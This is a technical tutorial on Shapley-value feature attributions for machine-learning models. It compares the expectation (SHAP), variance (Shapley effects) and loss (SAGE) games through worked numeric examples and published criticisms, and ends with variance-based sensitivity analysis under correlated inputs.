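# Choosing a Cooperative Game for Shapley-Based Explanations: Expectation, Variance and Prediction Loss

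## How a cooperative game becomes an explanation of a model

Shapley-based explanations describe how a machine-learning model uses its inputs. The model is a function f that takes several input features, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and predicts an outcome Y, such as the risk of a stroke. An explanation gives each feature a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to a meaningful total. The rule for splitting this total comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they gain together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953.

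Shapley-based methods use the same rule to divide a total among a model's features, but they divide different totals. SHAP, the best known, divides a single prediction. Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output over a population of inputs. SAGE divides the model's improvement in accuracy over a constant guess. The same feature of a model can therefore receive a large share of a single prediction but a small or even negative share of another total.

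### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players D = {1, …, d} and a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S), the payoff, to every subset S of the players. Each subset is called a coalition, and the set of all players is the grand coalition. The lecture *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) uses the example of a company, where the players are employees and v(S) is the profit the company would make with only the employees in S. When player i joins a coalition S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the player's marginal contribution to S.

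Suppose a company has two employees, Ana and Ben. Ana alone would earn 6, Ben alone would earn 2, and together they earn 12. Ana's marginal contribution is 6 if she arrives first and 12 − 2 = 10 if she joins Ben. Ben's is 2 if he arrives first and 12 − 6 = 6 if he joins Ana. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of arrival, which gives Ana (6 + 10)/2 = 8 and Ben (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Equivalently, they earn 4 more together than the sum of what they earn alone, and each gets their solo earnings plus half of that surplus.

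With more players the procedure stays the same and the number of orders grows to d!. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a small probability model: line the players up at random, with every order equally likely, and give each player the expected marginal contribution to those who stand ahead. The players ahead of i are exactly the coalition S in |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orders, where |S| is the number of players in S. The Shapley value of player i is therefore

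φ_i(v) = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of  |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ×  ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

A glove market from the same paper illustrates the weights. Two traders hold one right glove each, a third holds a left glove, a matched pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. The traders can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in all but the two orders in which she comes first, so her value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only when he arrives second, just after the left glove, which happens in one order, so his value is 1/6. Shapley remarks that a competitive market would push the price of the oversupplied glove to zero, whereas the value gives each of its owners a positive amount. Two features that carry the same information are in a similar position to the two right gloves.

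The Shapley value is the only rule that has four properties: efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and linearity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(D) − v(∅), the payoff of the grand coalition minus that of the empty one. This holds because, in any single order, each player's marginal contribution starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions sum to that difference. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The dummy property means that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Linearity means that if a game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those games. A company with two branches can therefore divide each branch's profit separately and add up the results, and if a thousand games are averaged into one,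 each player receives the average of their thousand shares.

### Three decisions behind every explanation

To explain a model with a cooperative game, an analyst treats the model's features as players. The payoff is harder to define, because a trained model does not come with a number for each subset of its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that each follows from three decisions: how to remove features from the model, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements.

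Removal takes some construction. Most models accept only a complete input, so a model of three features simply has no output for two. The analyst has to build a restricted model f_S, which makes a prediction from the features in S alone. Some methods put zeros or default values in the empty places. Others train a fresh model for every subset, which means 2^d models. The methods compared here keep the one trained model and average its predictions over the missing features, and they can do so in two ways. Write X for a random case from the population and x for a particular one. Conditional removal averages over the values that the missing features take among cases that share the known values:

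f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Marginal removal, which some authors call interventional, draws the missing features from the population at large, whatever the known values are:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

For example, a lending model that uses income and rent may have to score an applicant with a high income whose rent is missing. The conditional rule averages the model's predictions over the rents that high earners pay, while the marginal rule averages them over the rents that all applicants pay. Both rules give the average prediction E[f(X)] when no feature is known and f(x) when all are. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the two rules agree for every set of known features if the features are independent. If they are not, the marginal rule can feed the model combinations of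 values that never occur in the data, and the two rules can give different attributions.

Next the analyst chooses what to measure as features are added or removed. This may be the prediction for one case, the loss on that case (a penalty for the gap between prediction and truth, such as the squared difference), or the average loss over the whole dataset. Covert and Lundberg note in their survey that virtually any function of the output will work. Applying this choice to the restricted model gives the characteristic function.

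The game v has too many values to read, with eight for three features and more than a million for twenty. The third decision is how to compress them into one number per feature, and the Shapley value is only one way to do it. In the glove market, different methods give very different results. Some methods measure what the grand coalition loses when a single player leaves. By that measure each right glove is worth 0, since the other one can replace it, and the left glove is worth the full dollar. Other methods measure what each player achieves alone, which makes every glove worth 0. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, gives 1/4 to each right glove and 3/4 to the left one, which adds up to $1.25 for a market that earns a dollar. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value for explaining models because its values add up to exactly the total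 being divided and it accounts for interactions between players, though they allow that the Banzhaf value could suit some uses better.

An analyst can combine any answer to one of these questions with any answer to the others. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the shorter version of the survey, lists the combinations that existing methods use. In that list, SHAP in its original form, Shapley effects and SAGE all remove features conditionally and summarise with the Shapley value, so they differ only in the behaviour they measure.

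### Why the axioms cannot choose the payoff

A Shapley-based attribution has two stages. The characteristic function supplies 2^d payoffs, one for each subset of the d features, and the allocation rule turns them into d shares. Papers often justify Shapley attributions by the uniqueness theorem, that only one allocation rule satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) object that these axioms constrain only the allocation rule and take the payoffs as given. The axioms therefore cannot justify a choice of payoff, and even a fair allocation cannot repair a badly chosen one.

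Shapley values can satisfy all four axioms and have nothing to do with the model. For example, let v(S) be the total number of letters in the names of the features in S. Each feature adds the length of its own name to any coalition it joins, so the Shapley value of "age" is 3 and that of "weight" is 6. The shares are efficient, features with names of equal length receive equal credit, and the other two axioms also hold.

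Shapley's own account has the same condition. He defined the value "given the characteristic function", and he warned that such a function does not always describe a game adequately, for instance when players can make costly threats or have no common currency. In his economic examples, though, the payoff was mostly a fact about the world, such as the price of a pair of gloves or the size of a harvest. A model has no ready-made payoff, so whoever explains it has to invent one. The uniqueness result for SHAP is also conditional. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that only one additive attribution meets their three requirements, given a particular way of mapping missing features back to model inputs and with the prediction as the quantity to explain.

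The same gap matters when people use attributions to select features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the scores satisfy the Shapley axioms but are a poor guide to selecting a subset. The game has to match the statistical purpose, and satisfying the axioms does not ensure that it does.

Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the usual axioms help much with the third decision either. An analyst could give some orders of arrival more weight than others, for example to respect a known causal order among the features, and the shares would still add up to the total. Covert and colleagues disagree and regard the Shapley value as the most complete of the available summaries. The point about payoffs still holds, because a different allocation rule would also need a characteristic function.

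Il Idrissi and colleagues insist on keeping only one axiom, efficiency, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. They first choose a quantity worth explaining, then find a characteristic function that equals it when all features are present, and only then pick an allocation. The bars in any Shapley-based chart are shares of v(D) − v(∅), so computing that difference is a quick way to check what the chart explains. However, the total does not determine the payoffs of the coalitions in between. Conditional and marginal removal both give f(x) when all features are present, but they can still produce different attributions.

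### Three games for one model

Shapley effects are the oldest of the three methods, though not the first to apply the Shapley value to a model's output. Statisticians had already used the Shapley value to divide the R² of a linear regression, the proportion of variance it explains, among the predictors; Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, trace the practice to a book by Lindeman and colleagues from 1980. In 2014 Art Owen carried the idea over to sensitivity analysis, the field that asks which uncertain inputs drive the output of a computer simulation. He assumed independent inputs. Two years later Song and colleagues took up the dependent case and gave the measure its name in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. In the variance game a coalition is worth as much as the restricted model's predictions vary across the population:

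v(S) = Var(f_S(X_S)).

With no features, the restricted model is a constant, so the payoff is zero. With all features, the payoff is Var(f(X)), so the Shapley effects sum to this variance.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, but the practice of dividing a single prediction is older than Shapley effects: the survey by Covert and colleagues includes a method from 2009, by Štrumbelj and colleagues, that already used the Shapley value for this. The expectation game fixes one input x and takes the restricted prediction itself as the payoff:

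v(S) = f_S(x_S).

The total here is f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Both the total and the shares can be negative.

SAGE followed in 2020. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, wanted a feature's importance to reflect the predictive power it gives the model, and for that they needed the true outcome Y and a loss function ℓ. In the loss game a coalition is worth the expected loss it saves relative to the average prediction:

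v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)].

Fumagalli and colleagues define the same three games and label them local, sensitivity and risk. Their risk game omits the first term of the last formula, but this doesn't change the attributions because a constant added to every payoff cancels out of every marginal contribution. A more important difference between the three games is that only the loss game's formula includes Y.

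### An example with known numbers

A small artificial case shows what each game picks up. Three features X1, X2 and X3 are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is

Y = 2X1 + X2 + noise,

where the noise is independent of the features and has mean 0 and variance 1. The model under study is

f(x) = 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3.

The model gives X1 the correct weight, gives X2 half the weight it has in the outcome, and uses X3, which has nothing to do with Y. Training on a small sample in which X3 happened to move with the outcome could produce such a model. Under squared error, the best possible predictor from these features is 2x1 + x2, whose only error is the noise. The model's residual, Y − f(X), is 0.5X2 − X3 + noise. Its variance is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25, compared with 1 for the best predictor.

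The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0. With squared error as the loss, that is enough to work out the total in each game.

| Game | v(∅) | v(D) | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, for one input x | 0 | 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3 | the prediction f(x) |
| Variance | 0 | 4 + 0.25 + 1 | 5.25 |
| Loss | 0 | 6 − 2.25 | 3.75 |

The 6 in the last row is the variance of Y (4 + 1 + 1), which is also the squared error of always guessing the average.

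Because the features are independent, removing one replaces it with its mean of 0, so its term drops out. When only X1 and X2 are known, for example, the restricted model is 2x1 + 0.5x2. The conditional and marginal rules give the same restricted model for every coalition, so any differences between the three sets of attributions in this example must come from the payoff.

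## The expectation game: dividing one prediction (SHAP)

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", applies the expectation game to one input at a time, such as one patient or one loan applicant.

### From an input to its SHAP values

In the three-feature example, the model f(x) = 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3 predicts 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 for the input x = (1, 2, −1). Its average prediction is 0, which leaves 2 units to divide among the features.

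The calculation starts with the payoff f_S(x_S) of every coalition, which here is the sum of the known features' terms:

| Known features | Payoff f_S(x_S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X1 | 2 |
| X2 | 1 |
| X3 | −1 |
| X1, X2 | 3 |
| X1, X3 | 1 |
| X2, X3 | 0 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 2 |

Next come the marginal contributions. X1 raises the payoff from 0 to 2 if it arrives first, from 1 to 3 if it joins X2, from −1 to 1 if it joins X3, and from 0 to 2 if it joins both. It adds 2 every time, so its average contribution is also 2. In the same way, X2 always adds 1 and X3 always adds −1. The SHAP values are therefore 2, 1 and −1, and they sum to 2, as they should. For any model and input,

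f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ_1 + … + φ_d,

where φ_i is the SHAP value of feature i. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It is the efficiency axiom applied to the expectation game.

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP values can be computed directly. The value for feature i is w_i(x_i − E[X_i]), its weight w_i times its distance from its mean. Reporting w_i x_i, the feature's term in the model, would instead compare the feature with zero, which can be arbitrary, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. For example, a dataset may code men as 1 and women as 0, or the reverse, and an equivalent model can make the same predictions either way. Switching the coding changes the attributions based on w_i x_i but not the SHAP values.

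In most models the features interact, so a feature's marginal contribution depends on which others are already known, and the Shapley weights affect its Shapley value. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so software relies on approximations such as KernelSHAP, or on faster methods for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

### Up or down, not right or wrong

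A positive SHAP value means that the feature pushes the prediction up from the average, and a negative one means that it pushes it down, but the sign does not show whether the push makes the prediction more accurate. At x = (1, 2, −1), the best possible predictor, 2x1 + x2, gives 4. The model would predict 3 without its X3 term, but the term lowers the prediction to 2, so X3 has a SHAP value of −1 and moves the prediction further from 4. If x3 were +1 instead, its SHAP value would be +1 and the model would predict 4, but the match would be luck, because X3 has nothing to do with the outcome.

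The payoff does not include the true outcome Y, so shuffling all the outcomes in the dataset after training would leave every SHAP value unchanged.

The values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert it into a probability p. An analyst can use either as the payoff. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the score before conversion as the standard output for models with several classes. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports age's SHAP values for a mortality model as changes in the log hazard ratio, a logarithmic measure of the risk of death.

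This choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a model uses a single feature with three equally common values, for which it predicts probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99.99%. The average probability is about 80%, so a person at 90% is above average and the feature's SHAP value is +0.10. In log-odds, the three predictions are 0, 2.2 and 9.2, with an average of 3.8. The same person is now below average, and the SHAP value is −1.6. Log-odds stretch differences close to 0% and 100%, so the group at 99.99% raises the average much more. Both sets of values satisfy every Shapley axiom, but they divide different totals, and readers can't tell which total a chart uses unless its scale is labeled.

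### Mean absolute SHAP as a global summary

People often want to know which features matter to a model overall, but SHAP produces separate values for each input. The usual solution is to average the absolute SHAP values for each feature over the whole dataset. This average, called mean absolute SHAP, sets the length of each feature's bar in the SHAP bar chart.

In the three-feature example, the SHAP values at input (x1, x2, x3) are 2x1, 0.5x2 and x3. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so mean absolute SHAP is about 1.60 for X1, 0.40 for X2 and 0.80 for X3. X3 ranks above X2 even though X2 carries information about the outcome and X3 carries none. The ranking describes the model correctly, since the model gives X3 twice the weight of X2, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the chart that X3 is worth measuring.

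The bars also do not divide any stated total. They sum to 2.79, while the model's prediction differs from its mean by only 1.83 on average. The sum is larger because contributions with opposite signs cancel in a prediction but not in a sum of absolute values. For example, at x = (1, 2, −1) the absolute values add up to 4, although the prediction is only 2 above average. Taking absolute values breaks local accuracy, which holds for each input separately.

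Keeping the signs would not help, because each feature's signed SHAP values average to zero under conditional removal. For every coalition S, the average of f_S(X_S) over all inputs is E[f(X)], because averaging conditional averages gives the overall average. The averaged game therefore has the same payoff for every coalition, so every feature's Shapley value in it is 0. By linearity, this is also the feature's average SHAP value. Marginal removal gives the same result if the features are independent. If they are dependent, individual features can have non-zero averages, but these still sum to zero across features.

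Any average can also understate a feature that matters a great deal for a few people. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a condition that adds 5 to a risk score. The condition has a SHAP value of 4.95 for these patients, but its mean absolute SHAP value across all patients is only about 0.10. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that some features in its mortality data had low global importance but were among the most important for particular people. To show such features, it plots the individual SHAP values as points next to the bars.

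Until recently there was no valid way to attach a margin of error to these bars. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, prove that valid confidence intervals exist for the average of |φ_i|^p for any p ≥ 1, which includes mean absolute and mean squared SHAP, under conditions on the data and on the quality of the estimates involved. They also show that estimating everyone's SHAP value and averaging the results is not enough, because errors in the estimated values carry over into the average. For the usual interval to be right, those errors would have to shrink faster than 1/√n in a sample of n cases, which is generally impossible. Mean absolute SHAP is harder still because the absolute value has a kink at zero, and many people may have a SHAP value of exactly zero, since a feature can be irrelevant to part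 of the population.

Their theorems apply to explanations of E[Y | X], the true average outcome for each input, whereas most SHAP charts explain a fitted model. In the three-feature example, this function is 2x1 + x2, and its mean absolute SHAP values are 1.60, 0.80 and 0. X2 now outranks X3, so the misleading order came from flaws in the fitted model. The payoff still does not include a loss, and labels are needed only to estimate E[Y | X].

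### Interactions, copies and advice

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that SHAP values measure feature importance even for a single prediction. One of their examples is a model that multiplies together independent features with mean 0. If any feature is missing, the average prediction is 0, so only the grand coalition has a non-zero payoff and each feature receives an equal share. For f(x) = x1·x2 at x = (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet raising x2 by 1 would add 10 to the prediction, while raising x1 by 1 would add only 0.1.

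Kumar and colleagues trace this to additivity, the part of the linearity axiom that concerns sums of games. They compare the Shapley value with a cruder rule that gives dummy players nothing and everyone else an equal share. This rule has the other properties they list but not additivity, and it would be useless for a linear model because it ignores the weights. For a product, the Shapley value gives the same equal shares as the cruder rule. Equal credit is defensible here, since neither factor can move the average prediction without the other. But the example shows that SHAP values can't be read as a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

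Another objection to conditional removal is that copying a feature can change SHAP values even though the model and its predictions stay the same. If we add an exact copy of X1 to the three-feature example, knowing the copy is as good as knowing X1, so the two split the credit and get 1 each. X1 then has the same SHAP value as X2, when before it had twice as much. When features interact, adding a copy can also change the shares of the other features. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore get different SHAP values for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditors include a second feature that perfectly matches it.

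People who receive an explanation often want to know what to change, and a SHAP value can mislead them. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. A person with x = 1 gets the maximum score, 2, so any change in x would lower the score. The average prediction is 0, so this person's SHAP value is +2. Because x is above average and its contribution is positive, the explanation wrongly suggests that a higher x would bring a higher score.

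Comparing many people's SHAP values does not solve this problem. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a heart disease model for a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. A plot of other patients shows values near zero at age 53, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older. This does not follow, because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features, and the prediction depends on all of them. In one of their plots, the SHAP value of age rises with age among similar patients, while the patient's predicted risk falls as age alone increases.

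The doctor's reading is safe if the model is additive, that is, a sum of single-feature functions. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, and when that feature changes, the SHAP value changes by the same amount as the prediction. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a group of similar patients. If the variance of each SHAP value among patients who share the same value of that feature is at most ε on average, then some additive model matches f within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. They propose that whoever supplies the explanation also supply a card showing how much predictions change when one feature varies. If the card shows a wide range, the doctor should not read the plot this way.

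Kumar and colleagues also question the use of E[f(X)] as the point of comparison. SHAP values explain why the model predicted f(x) rather than E[f(X)], but there may be no case in the data with a prediction near E[f(X)]. If a model gives half the population a risk near 0 and the other half a risk near 1, the average is about 0.5, a prediction that nobody receives or would expect.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHAP explanations help people in practice, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. It compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features, with a control condition without explanations. No version made the participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The study covers one kind of task, deciding whether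 a case is risky, and provides little evidence about uses such as debugging a model. It does suggest that a better removal rule alone would not have helped these reviewers.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest SHAP value

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order even when computed exactly. They judge the ranking by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their values in x guarantees that prediction, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

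*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a small decision tree with four binary features. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 are a sufficient set, because if they stay at 0, the output stays at 0 whatever feature 1 is. The set is minimal, because the output could be 1 if any of the three were free to change, and there is no other minimal sufficient set. Features 2, 3 and 4 are therefore relevant and feature 1 is irrelevant.

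For the SHAP values, treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. Three of them have an output of 1, so the average output is 3/16 and the total to divide is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. Features 2, 3 and 4 play identical roles, so it only matters how many of them are known:

| Known among features 2, 3 and 4 | Payoff without feature 1 | Payoff with feature 1 | Feature 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
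| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random ordering of the features, feature 1 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its SHAP value is therefore the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The other three features split the rest of the total, −3/16 − 11/64 = −23/64, equally, so each has a SHAP value of about −0.120. Feature 1 has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms, although it is the only irrelevant feature.

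Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because it rules out eight inputs for which the output is always 0. Feature 1 stops affecting the expected output only when all the other features are known. It changes the payoff of most coalitions, so it is not a dummy player and the example breaks none of the Shapley axioms.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that feature 1 plays no part in either fixing the output at 0 or changing it. They therefore reject the defence that its positive SHAP value marks it as pushing towards 1 and that only negative values explain an output of 0. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.7%, this happens between two features whose values have the same sign, so a difference in sign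 cannot explain every case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value of all the features, as in the worked example.

These percentages count a function as affected if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about one in ten of all function-input pairs. These figures give every possible function equal weight, but training favours some functions, so they do not measure how often the problem arises in real models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of binary features, but does not establish how they are distributed. Conversely, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of exactly 0.

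How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. SHAP correctly describes how the average output changes as information comes in, but it gives a wrong answer about which features guarantee the decision.

### Keeping the Shapley value and replacing the payoff

Huang and Marques-Silva first presented their examples as a case against using Shapley values for explanation. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they and Olivier Létoffé narrowed this criticism, arguing that the fault lies entirely with the characteristic function. They propose several new characteristic functions to use with the ordinary Shapley value.

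*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a payoff based on sufficiency: v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 work on voting, in which a coalition either has enough votes to win or does not. A feature gets credit in the orders of arrival where it completes a sufficient set. In the decision tree above, a coalition has payoff 1 only if it contains features 2, 3 and 4. Whichever of the three arrives last completes the set, so each gets 1/3, and feature 1 gets 0.

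*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls the resulting values "corrected SHAP scores". A feature's corrected score is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires this property of any payoff for explanations. It also requires the payoff to work for outputs that are not numbers, such as the name of a disease, which the expectation game cannot do directly because a set of names has no average. Researchers working on database queries have also taken up the relevance objection, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value as candidates to replace SHAP scores.

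The new payoff gives up local accuracy. The corrected scores always sum to 1, however far the prediction is above or below the average. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. They also don't reflect how likely different inputs are. A set of features that secures the prediction for all but one input in a million gets the same payoff as the empty set.

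For some models, the scores from the sufficiency payoff carry almost no information. In the three-feature example, each feature is normally distributed and can take any value, so leaving even one free could change the prediction by any amount. Only the grand coalition is sufficient, and all three features score 1/3 at every input. The scores would be the same if the weights were 200, 0.5 and 1. Allowing some tolerance around the prediction would not change this, because the prediction could still move by any amount. The sufficiency payoff suits classifiers with a few discrete outputs much better.

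Sufficiency can also be harder to compute with than the expectation game, which needs only averages that can be estimated from a sample of cases. Sufficiency is a claim about every possible input, so a sample can disprove it but can't prove it. Checking it may require automated reasoning tools, which can be slow for large models. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), which develops related scores, acknowledges that SHAP can be very efficient in practice and that its own approach may have to deal with an exponential number of explanations. As one remedy, it suggests considering only sampled inputs, or only those close to x, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the inputs left out.

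## The variance game: dividing the spread of a model's output (Shapley effects)

Engineers and scientists often use computer models called simulators to calculate, for example, how high a river will flood or how much radiation a medical scan delivers. Some of a simulator's inputs are uncertain, so sensitivity analysis treats the inputs as random variables, which makes the output f(X) random too. Knowing which inputs make the output vary can help an engineer decide which to measure more precisely and which to hold fixed.

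A trained machine-learning model can replace the simulator. The variance then measures how much the model's predictions differ from case to case, not how uncertain any single prediction is. If a model predicts a risk of 1% for some patients and 99% for others, its predictions have a high variance even though each one is nearly certain.

### Sobol' indices and the product of two inputs

The standard measures in this field are the Sobol' indices, and each input has two. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the input explains alone:

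Var(E[f(X) | X_i]) / Var(f(X)).

The total index is the share that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known:

E[Var(f(X) | X_rest)] / Var(f(X)).

An input's first-order and total indices can be as far apart as 0 and 1. Let f(x) = x1·x2, where X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, so the output has mean 0 and variance 1. If only X1 is known, the average prediction is 0 whatever its value, as in the expectation game, so the first-order index of X1 is 0. If only X2 is known, the remaining variance is X2², which averages 1, so the total index of X1 is 1. X2 has the same indices by symmetry. The first-order indices therefore sum to 0 and the total indices to 2, so neither set divides the variance of 1.

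The variance game divides the variance of the model's output among the inputs. Its payoff, v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]), is the variance explained by the inputs in S. For the product, this is 0 if one input is known and 1 if both are. The input added second therefore contributes the full 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley effect of 1/2. Some authors divide Shapley effects by the total variance, so that they sum to 1 rather than to Var(f(X)).

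For independent inputs, Owen proved in 2014 that the Shapley effect always lies between the two Sobol' indices, if all three use the same scale. The reason is that a function of independent inputs splits into uncorrelated pieces: one for each input alone, one for the interaction of each pair, and so on. The variances of the pieces add up to the total. If σ_u² is the variance of the piece that belongs to the set of inputs u, then

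φ_i = Σ over all u containing i of σ_u² / |u|.

The first-order index counts only the piece for input i alone, while the total index counts the full value of every piece that involves i. The Shapley effect divides each piece equally among the inputs involved, so it lies between these two Sobol' indices. They are easier to compute than the Shapley effect, which makes them practical bounds. The bounds are tight if there is little interaction, but for the product they are 0 and 1 and give no information.

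### Shapley effects in the three-feature example

In the three-feature example, f(x) = 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3, each known feature contributes the variance of its own term. This gives the following payoffs:

| Known features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X1 | 4 |
| X2 | 0.25 |
| X3 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | 4.25 |
| X1, X3 | 5 |
| X2, X3 | 1.25 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 5.25 |

X1 adds 4 to every coalition it joins, X2 adds 0.25 and X3 adds 1. These are their Shapley effects, which sum to the total variance of 5.25. X1 accounts for 76% of it, X2 for 5% and X3 for 19%. The model has no interactions, so both Sobol' indices give the same shares.

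For any linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley effect of input i is w_i² times the input's variance, where w_i is its weight. X1 has four times the weight of X2, so its Shapley effect is sixteen times as large because the weight is squared. Its mean absolute SHAP value is only four times as large.

Owen and Prieur show that an input's Shapley effect doesn't depend on its units. If an analyst records a length in centimetres instead of metres and adjusts the model to match, the effect stays the same. This also holds for any other reversible transformation, such as taking the logarithm of a positive input. Two inputs that determine each other exactly therefore have equal effects, even if the model gives one a million times the weight of the other.

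### Adding inputs or taking them away

The variance game has a second form. Instead of counting the variance that the inputs in S explain, we can count the variance that remains, on average, when all the others are known:

w(S) = E[Var(f(X) | X_rest)].

Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum proved in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that this payoff gives the same Shapley values. The total variance is always the sum of the part that a set of known inputs explains and the average part that it leaves unexplained, so

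w(S) = v(D) − v(D∖S).

Game theorists call w the dual of v. Consider an order of arrival in which the inputs in A come before input i and those in B come after it. In the dual game, input i adds

w(A ∪ {i}) − w(A) = v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B).

The right-hand side is what i adds in the original game in the reversed order, because the inputs in B then come first. Every order has exactly one reverse, so averaging over all orders gives the same result in both games. For the product x1·x2, the input that arrives second adds 1 in the original game and the input that arrives first adds 1 in the dual, so each input gets 1/2 in both games.

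### Correlated inputs

Shapley effects became popular mainly because they still divide the variance when inputs are correlated. Sobol' indices no longer do, even for a simple sum. Let f(x) = x1 + x2, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, X1 has standard deviation 1, X2 has standard deviation 2 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of the output is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, where the last 2 comes from the correlation. The formulas of Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give these results, with the Sobol' indices multiplied by the total variance to make them comparable:

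| Measure | X1 | X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index × 7 | 4 | 6.25 | 10.25 |
| Total index × 7 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Shapley effect | 2.375 | 4.625 | 7 |

If X1 = x1, the expected value of X2 is x1, so the best prediction from X1 alone is 2x1, which has variance 4. But once X2 is known, X1 adds only 0.75 to the explained variance. The difference, 3.25, is variance that either input could explain. The first-order indices count it twice and the total indices leave it out, while the Shapley effects give half of it to each input. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes the same pattern in linear regression, where some traditional importance measures count the overlap between correlated predictors twice and others ignore it.

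The overlap can also be negative. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the output is 3, and X1 alone explains none of it because the expected contribution of X2 cancels that of X1. X1 still adds 0.75 once X2 is known, so its Shapley effect is the average of 0 and 0.75, which is 0.375, and X2 gets the remaining 2.625.

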